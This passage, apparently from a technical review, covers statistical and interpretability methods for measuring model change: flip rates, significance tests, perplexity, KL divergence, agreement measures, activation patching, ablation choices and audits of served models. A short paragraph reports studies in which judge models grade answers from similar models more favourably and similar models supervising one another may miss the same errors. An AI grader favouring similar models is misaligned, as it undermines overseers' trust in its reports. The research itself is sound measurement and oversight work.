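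Dutta and colleagues also read the replies and judged the 4-bit model clearly worse at following instructions. They acknowledge that this was subjective, and one of their verdicts is debatable. On a question about a satellite that slows down, they marked only the original model correct, for answering that the orbit gets wider. A slower circular orbit is wider, but braking a satellite lowers its orbit, as both quantized copies answered.

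### Flips and sampling error

Flips also occur in an unchanged model, because small rounding differences can change the answer when two options score almost equally. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) objects to using the flip rate to measure damage for this reason. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a noise floor, which is the flip rate between two runs of the same model.

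Kübler and colleagues also object to treating an accuracy change of up to two points as negligible, since a change of that size can be strong evidence of real degradation. The strength of the evidence depends on the flip rate. If two models are equally accurate overall and a fraction $p$ of $N$ answers flips, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p/N}$, which is 1.1 points in the opening example. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.0 points, which is too high because the models answer the same questions and mostly agree.

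McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose the changed model loses 75 answers and gains 45, so that accuracy falls by 3 points with the same 120 flips. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 75 of the 120 flips would be losses only about 0.4% of the time. Treating the two scores as independent gives such a drop a probability of about 7%, which most researchers would not count as evidence. Kübler and colleagues quantized the attention computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the data that this computation stores. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points over several datasets, but chance alone would produce such a result about once in 59,000 trials.

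If the test finds no significant difference, the models may still differ, since a small test can miss a large change. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions an evaluator needs to show that the true difference is within a chosen tolerance $m$:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p}{m^2}\approx\frac{6.18\,p}{m^2}$$

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall larger than $m$ and one to rule out a rise larger than $m$. The number of questions given by the formula is a minimum, because it gives two equally accurate models an 80% chance of passing each test at the usual 5% error rate, but only about a 60% chance of passing both. At the 12% flip rate of the opening example and a tolerance of two points, that minimum is 1,855 questions, so the 1,000 in the example are too few. A tolerance of one point would require four times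 as many. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters and their compressed copies. The median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but individual answers had still flipped in 128 of those.

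Two compressed copies of one model can be even harder to tell apart by accuracy. Singh made 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples of calibration text, and tested them on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Only the GPTQ copy was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the AWQ copy was right on 8.54%, so their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points. This was the most extreme of eight combinations of model and test, but in five of the eight, changing the calibration sample could reverse which method scored higher.

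Some differences come from the scoring software rather than the model. In a small side experiment, Singh changed the rule that extracts the final number from a GSM8K solution. One model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical.

### Cancellation in perplexity

Perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next:

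$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over five tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 5. Because perplexity depends on an average, gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If a model gives two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.4 each, and its compressed copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both have a perplexity of 2.5 on those tokens.

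Dutta and colleagues found signs of such cancellation in quantized copies of Llama-2-13B. On Wikipedia text, the changes in token log-probabilities were roughly symmetric around zero. They illustrated the danger by adding random noise to the chat version's log-probabilities.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | Tokens predicted correctly | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0 |
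| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 |

This experiment exaggerates the problem, because perplexity can stay constant under such noise only if the noisy probabilities no longer sum to 1. A real model's softmax rescales them to sum to 1, and after rescaling, independent noise with a mean of zero raises the average negative log-probability by exactly the expected KL. With a KL of 0.20, perplexity would rise from 5.70 to about 7.0.

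How much gains and losses in prediction cancel depends on whether the text came from the reference model or from people. On text sampled from the reference model, the expected rise in the logarithm of perplexity equals the KL divergence, so gains cannot fully offset losses on average. On text written by people, the changed model may predict some tokens better than the reference model does, and these gains can offset losses on other tokens, so perplexity can hide large changes.

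### Volume and direction

A change in accuracy depends on how many answers flip and on how many of the flips are gains. If $V$ of $N$ answers flip and a fraction $f$ of the flips are gains, there are $fV$ gains and $(1-f)V$ losses, so

$$\text{new accuracy}=\text{old accuracy}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

Nikolić and colleagues call $V$ the volume of disagreement and $f$ its direction. If 120 of 1,000 answers flip, the score stays the same with 60 gains, falls by 2.4 points with 48 and rises by 2.4 points with 72. Kübler and colleagues use the same formula but write it with the share of losses.

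Nikolić and colleagues used this split to explain why KL did not correlate with benchmark scores among the 17 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B closest to the original. They also tested 41 versions of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialized for programming. The benchmarks covered programming, maths, following instructions and using software tools, and the main KL measurements used Wikipedia text. The table gives rank correlations.

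| KL divergence compared with | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all versions (28 and 41) | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Average score, near-reference versions (17 and 16) | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Volume, near-reference versions | +0.94 | +0.55 |
| Direction, near-reference versions | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| Direction, all versions | −0.70 | −0.86 |

Among versions close to the reference, those with a higher KL had more flips, but KL was only weakly related to the share of gains. Over the full range, a higher KL also went with a smaller share of gains, as one would expect if badly damaged models come closer to guessing.

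The researchers repeated the comparison with 14 variants of the measure on Qwen and 13 on Devstral. These included the median and 99th percentile of KL, changes in perplexity, agreement on the top token, longer contexts, and KL computed on replies alone using only the top 20 or 60 tokens. Among the near-reference versions, no correlation was stronger than 0.25 in either direction. The variants overlap heavily, so they are not independent confirmations, but they make it unlikely that the result was due to a poor choice of text or average.

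KL may be of only limited use for individual prompts. Nikolić and colleagues measured it separately on each programming problem in LiveCodeBench for five near-reference Qwen versions. Its geometric mean was only 8% to 22% higher on problems that a version failed than on those it solved.

They then paired one further version with each of five others and, for each pair, looked at the 163 to 190 problems that exactly one of the two solved. Choosing the version with the lower KL on each problem picked the successful one only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. However, the shared version had two to eight times the average KL of the others, so the rule probably chose the other version on most problems. If so, the rule's low success rate mainly reflects which version was better at programming.

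The near-zero correlations do not show that KL is uninformative near the reference. With so few versions, the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral. Nikolić and colleagues also defined "near-reference" by a KL limit below which the correlation was not statistically significant, so the definition partly guarantees the result. When they instead used all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting versions with similar scores also weakens any correlation with the score.

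The 17 Qwen versions may also have been too close in average score to rank. Their averages ranged only from 0.707 to 0.731, and if most of that spread is benchmark noise, no measure could have put the versions in the right order.

Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including some of those tested, and benefits from the conclusion. ByteShape's Qwen version at 4.15 bits per weight had a KL of 0.050, compared with 0.033 for a competitor's version of nearly the same size, but it had the highest average score of all 28, at 0.731 against the competitor's 0.726. The company's interest in the result does not make the finding wrong, and others can repeat the tests because all the versions are public.

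Whether these results count against KL depends on the engineer's goal. An engineer looking for the version with the best benchmark score can use KL to discard damaged versions, but should compare the rest on the intended task. When replacing a model in a product that already works, the engineer may care more about preserving the original model's answers, because each flip from right to wrong can break something customers rely on, even if another answer improves. KL suits that purpose better because it correlated with the number of flips in both models, though less closely in Devstral.

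A low flip rate does not guarantee fidelity either, because a model's scores can shift a long way without changing the answer. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Quantization to 4 bits flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers. But it could still move the yes and no scores towards those the model gives when average image data replaces the real picture, which suggests the quantized model relied less on the image.

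### Agreement beyond chance

Flip rates are harder to interpret for two independently trained models. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance, compared with 50% for two models that are each right half the time.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, then

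$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

$\kappa$ is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the opening example, both models score 70%, and exactly one of them is correct on 12% of questions. Observed agreement is therefore 0.88, expected agreement is 0.58 and $\kappa$ is 0.71. If both models instead scored 94%, again with 60 losses and 60 gains, they would have no errors in common and $\kappa$ would be −0.06. Models with the same flip rate can therefore share most of their errors or none of them.

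Geirhos and colleagues compared image classifiers with people on the same pictures. On line drawings, a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network reached a $\kappa$ of 0.79. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, $\kappa$ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. A network modelled on the primate visual system did no better. The networks clearly made different mistakes from people, although the gap was smaller for silhouettes. Shared errors would be weaker evidence that two systems work alike, since they can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

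Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses of error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores probabilities. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for $\kappa$ but redefines its two ingredients for multiple-choice questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\sum_i p_1(i)\,p_2(i),\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\operatorname{mean}_x\frac{1}{k_x-1}$$

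Here $p_1(i)$ and $p_2(i)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $i$ of question $x$, $k_x$ is the number of options, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that they give to the correct option. Observed agreement is the chance that answers sampled at random from the two models match.

Goel and colleagues illustrate it with two questions that have two options each. The first option is correct in question 1, and the second is correct in question 2.

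| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance that draws match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Question 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.56 |

Both models prefer the first option on each question, so they both get question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and their error consistency is 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21.

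CAPA is unsuitable for checking a compressed copy against its original, because uncertain predictions lower it even when the models are identical. Comparing model 1 with itself gives an observed agreement of 0.75 and a CAPA of 0.49, although the total variation is zero.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models that grade other models favour those similar to themselves. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its grade averaged 0.84. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B had scored higher, with 51% against 41%.

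Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They worry that models which supervise one another could miss the same errors. Part of the trend toward similar mistakes may come from the tests. CAPA estimates chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally attractive. If one of three wrong options attracts 80% of wrong answers and the others 10% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will choose the same option 66% of the time rather than 33%. Errors in the answer key would also make good models look alike, since they would agree on the correct answers that the key marks wrong.

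Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a baseline that accounts for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they estimate chance agreement on a question from how often the other 36 choose the same wrong answer. They then test whether the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts predict which pairs share mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

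Similarity in meaning hardly predicted agreement on wrong answers. Average corrected agreement was 0.141 for the pairs whose replies were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A measure based on file compression predicted it better. Two replies share patterns of wording and structure if compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately, and Tieman and Markou correct this saving for how often each character occurs. Average agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most shared patterns to 0.086 among those with the fewest. After they controlled for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors was a modest −0.22. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but statistically clear on only four.

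## Measuring the effect of removing one part of a network

To find out what one part of a network does, researchers run the network on a prompt, overwrite that part's output, and see how the network's final output changes. The part might be a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which is one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer. An ablation replaces the part's output with a value that carries no information about the prompt, such as zero, while activation patching uses the value from a run on a different prompt.

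Patching can show more specifically than ablation what information a layer handles. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If zeroing a layer spoils this answer, the layer may have processed the landmark, or it may have detected that the text is in English. Patching in the layer's value from "The Louvre is in" changes the information about the landmark and leaves the rest unchanged.

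Researchers can copy values in either direction. Copying a value from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the original value was necessary for "Rome", and copying the other way tests whether the Colosseum value is sufficient for it. The two tests can give different results when two heads are involved. If either head can supply the answer alone, replacing one head's value in the Colosseum run has no effect, but copying one head's value into the Louvre run produces "Rome". If the answer needs both heads, replacing one value is enough to lose "Rome", but copying one is not enough to produce it.

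The researcher also has to choose a readout, the number that summarizes how the output changed.

### Four readouts

Suppose a question has a right answer, a tempting wrong answer and one other option. A researcher runs the model three times: once unaltered, once without part A and once without part B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability.

| Run | Logits (right, wrong, other) | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Loss | KL from unaltered run |
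|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Without part A | 7, 5, 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Without part B | 3.55, 3, 4 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Removing part A raises both logits by 2, so the difference stays at 2, but the right answer's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.84. Part A therefore seems to do nothing for the task when measured by logit difference, but seems harmful when measured by probability or loss. It lowers both answers relative to the third option without affecting the choice between them.

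KL divergence has the opposite fault. It registers the removal of part A but does not show whether the change helped. Its value is the same when part B is removed, even though that removal makes the other option the model's first choice.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an early systematic comparison of readouts. One of its tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". If a head raises the logits of all names equally, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" doesn't change, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model chooses between the two.

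Probability was worse than logit difference and KL at finding heads that lower the correct name's logit. GPT-2 Small has two such heads. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time into runs on an altered prompt, which had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03. No head could lower it by more than 0.03, and they counted a head as detected only if it lowered the probability by about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by only 0.022, so they could not detect it using probability, but they detected both heads using either of the other measures.

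The readout also affected where factual knowledge seemed to reside in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Restoring values at the last token of a sentence's subject had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when measured by logit difference.

Both papers recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that it fits the way transformers work, because each part adds its output to a running total and so tends to add a fixed amount to the logit difference. However, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

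But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can improve when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose that on the altered prompt the logits of the right answer, the wrong answer and a third token are 3, 5 and 4, that all other tokens have negligible probability, and that a patch makes every logit in the vocabulary equal. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, halfway to its value of 2 on the original prompt, as if the patch had restored half of the ability. But in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the right answer's probability falls from about 0.09 to 0.00002. They therefore advise computing several readouts, which takes little extra compute once the model has run.

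### Later work on readouts

Some later papers adapt the logit difference to the task. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses four-option questions and measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the average change over all the options. This captures the effect of parts that help by lowering the logits of wrong options. Removing part A would also change this measure, because the right answer's logit rises by 2 and the average by only 1.33.

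Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect on tasks the model already fails. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) includes an arithmetic task on which accuracy was too low to register further damage. The right answer's average log-probability was −7.44, equivalent to a probability of about 0.0006, but it still changed measurably when the researchers ablated single attention heads.

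Rounding errors can make KL divergence infinite, and so unusable as a measure of the effect of a removal. This happened in some of the experiments in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which therefore left KL out of its main results, though KL led to similar conclusions.

Readouts taken inside the network need to be checked separately against the output. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patched three components of one layer and found that they shifted an internal readout by nearly the same amount, between 1.63 and 1.83, but their effects on the gap between two candidate answers were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35.

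The choice of readout matters most when researchers search for circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that is supposed to perform a particular task, and researchers test it by keeping it intact and replacing the values in the rest of the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of search methods, computes two scores from the logit difference. The first improves as the circuit favours the right answer more strongly, and the second worsens as the circuit's logit difference moves away from the full model's in either direction. A circuit with one and a half times the full model's logit difference therefore does better on the first score, but worse on the second, than a circuit that matches the full model.

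In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether readouts identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by KL, logit difference and probability difference, using the same runs for all three. In most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit scored higher in 18.0% of pairs by KL, 16.4% by logit difference and 17.6% by probability difference. The worse circuit scored higher on all three in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement among readouts is some evidence that a circuit is better but does not guarantee it.

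### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The size and direction of a part's effect can also be measured separately, much like the volume and direction of answer flips. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) for the weights of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million "virtual weights", most of which give the direct effect of one unit, such as an input token or a learned feature, on another unit or on an output logit.

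A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. The estimate is the half-variance formula again, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to each logit on input $x$, and $p$ is the model's next-token distribution. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

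If a weight adds $a$ to the logit of a single token whose probability is $p$, the term inside the average, including its factor of one half, is $\tfrac12p(1-p)a^2$. For example, adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one half gives 0.031 nats. Removing that weight raises the loss by 0.281 when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.219 when it doesn't. If the token comes next half the time, as its probability implies, the loss rises by 0.031 on average, the same as the effectiveness. But the loss falls by 0.019 on average if the token comes next only 40% of the time, so in that case the weight is harmful.

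The same holds for any weight. As with perplexity, if the text followed the model's own probabilities, removing a weight would raise the average loss by the KL divergence, so no weight could be harmful. Harmful weights exist because the model's predictions are imperfect. Turner and colleagues attribute many of them to a lack of space, because thousands of tokens and features interact through vectors with only 256 entries. They call weights that are useless or harmful for this reason interference weights.

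The main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to the output, the largest weight raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It rarely has much effect, because other contributions keep "utions" improbable. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the weight for "E", the correct ending, to second place.

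A weight's size is not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raise the scores of the tokens that make up Chinese characters, which is helpful.

Turner and colleagues then measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens of text. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others were harmful, while the most effective weights were all helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

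That still leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret. In a larger sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though most only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness if the effects of removing individual weights added up. The evidence comes from one very small model, and measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation even there.

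### The replacement value

Ablating part of a network means replacing its output with some other value, because later layers still require an input. The choice of that value can change the measured effect more than the measure used to compare the network's outputs.

Suppose a component outputs 10 on half of all prompts and 12 on the other half. The next layer subtracts 11, and the result, −1 or 1, is the logit gap between two possible tokens. Replacing the output with its mean, 11, gives both tokens a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from the unaltered model averages 0.11 nats. Resample ablation, which uses the component's value on another randomly chosen prompt, gives an average of 0.23 nats because it reverses the gap half the time. Zero ablation sets the gap to −11 on every prompt, so the model becomes almost certain of one token and the average rises to 4.9 nats.

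Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of false or contradictory information in the replacement value. In the example, all three methods delete the same information, and the extra damage from resampling and zeroing is spoofing.

To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that does the least damage:

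$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when component $A$ is set to $a$, and $L$ is a loss that measures the difference between the two outputs. One way to remove $A$ is to replace its value with the constant that minimizes the average of $L$ over prompts. To search for this constant, we can start from the mean value of $A$ and adjust it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a lower average loss than the best constant, because the average loss of a random replacement is a weighted average of the losses for individual constants.

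Li and Janson compared the methods on the task with John and Mary for every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods.

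Optimal ablation measures only how much the model relies on how a component's output varies from prompt to prompt. If a component outputs 11 on every prompt in the task, the best constant to replace it with is 11 and the measured effect is zero, even if the model would fail without that output.

Zero ablation can also make a result look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other prompts. Zeroing also removes the parts that lower the predicted token's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

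Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by automated methods. The worse circuit scored higher under KL in 18.0% of pairs when resampled values replaced the removed parts, 27.6% when means did and 41.2% when zeros did. Part of this difference may arise because they always used resampled values to decide which circuit was better.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these replacement values on a single scale, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its own value, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. If a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. For the false statement it is a dose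 of +2, which doubles the signal.

The choice of replacement value matters much less when researchers replace weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that replacing weights with zero or with the matrix's average weight gave nearly the same KL divergence, because the average was already close to zero.

### When removing a part changes little

Many ablations hardly affect the output. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) removed 60 attention heads from GPT-2 Small, one at a time, and no single removal changed the output by more than 0.005 nats.

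Part of the reason is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, which makes small effects look even smaller. By Pinsker's inequality, up to 5% of the probability can move when the KL divergence is only 0.005 nats.

Thresholds inside the network can also block a small disturbance. A feature that is well below its activation threshold stays at zero when its input shifts slightly. A linear estimate therefore assigns no effect to a weight that keeps a feature switched off, so Turner and colleagues recalculated the feature's activation without the weight. Attention has a softer threshold. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score changes by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A small change in score therefore has almost no effect, but a large one can change where the head attends.

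Another possibility is that other parts make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when researchers disable a main head, and cite a study in which other parts restored about 70% of the lost effect. Backup heads are hard to identify by ablating heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored rankings of heads on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings from single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while those from a method that accounts for joint removals scored at least 0.94.

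Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair happens without a backup switching on. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Even in the unaltered model, many later neurons counteracted the signal from these neurons in proportion to its strength. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit difference and a later one responds by subtracting 2.1. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 0.9.

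Of the 81 later directions the researchers tested (mostly single neurons), 52 opposed the main neurons in this way and 16 reinforced them. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of intermediate doses well, which is more consistent with a proportional response than a sudden switch. They chose these directions for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the shares that opposed or reinforced the main neurons may differ in the rest of the network.

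## Testing whether a served model has changed

A customer who suspects that a provider has replaced or compressed a model can compare the service's answers with the original model's. Two runs of the same unchanged model will almost always differ somewhat, so the customer needs to know whether the measured difference exceeds this noise floor.

### Why an unchanged model varies

At temperatures well above zero, most of the noise comes from sampling. In the "Paris" example, two draws from the reference model give different tokens 54% of the time.

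Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but not rounding noise. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000 because rounding discards each 4, whereas 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions, so a customer's logits depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, names this varying load as the main reason that outputs vary on nearly all services. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from the same work in which 1,000 greedy runs of Qwen3-235B on one input produced 80 different outputs.

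Hardware adds more noise, because a provider may send successive requests to different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter replies significantly. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

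### Two-sample and permutation tests

A tester can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of observations could have come from the same distribution. One set comes from the reference, which may be a local copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service now. The tester summarizes the difference between the sets as one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if nothing has changed. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change.

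A permutation test calculates the p-value without a formula for the noise. Suppose one token's log-probability was −1.00, −1.01, −1.02 and −1.03 in four requests last week, and −1.06, −1.07, −1.08 and −1.09 in four requests today. The averages differ by 0.06. If nothing has changed, the labels "last week" and "today" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight numbers into two labeled groups of four are equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference of at least 0.06, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. For larger samples, software uses a random selection of divisions.

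The reasoning fails if the requests in a group share some other influence. If all of today's requests went to one machine and last week's to another, the test may detect a difference between the machines rather than a change in the model.

### Comparing the returned text

Many services return only text. For this case, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, which is a function $k$ that scores the similarity of two texts. For answers to the same prompt from a reference $P$ and a service $Q$,

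$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_P')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q,y_Q')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_Q)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each set of answers, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the models are identical, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is zero.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that records only whether each answer is correct turns the test into a comparison of accuracy. A kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others can detect any difference in principle, but long answers rarely repeat, so in a small sample every score may be zero. A kernel that counts all shared substrings can also detect any difference with enough samples, but it takes a lot of computation.

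Gao and colleagues favour a kernel, related to the Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The MMD then equals the sum, over positions and tokens, of the squared difference between how often the reference and the service produce that token at that position. It ignores which tokens occur together. If the reference outputs "red apple" and "green pear" equally often, and the service outputs "red pear" and "green apple" equally often, the MMD is zero because each word is as common at each position in both.

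Despite this gap, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples in simulations. Gao and colleagues had five models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens. With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages.

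They then audited 31 commercial endpoints where, in the summer of 2024, nine companies claimed to serve one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, and the distance between its Llama-3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Coding problems and general instructions exposed more deviations than the Wikipedia passages. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though according to the paper, no provider learned of the work before its release.

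Comparing texts position by position also makes the test sensitive to trivial changes in formatting. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that this test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

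### Comparing embedded answers

An embedding model turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity. A missing space or a paraphrase should hardly affect this similarity. But it can also stay high when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives examples from medicine.

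| First text | Second text | Cosine from three embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour | Evidence of tumour | 0.80, 0.87, 0.96 |
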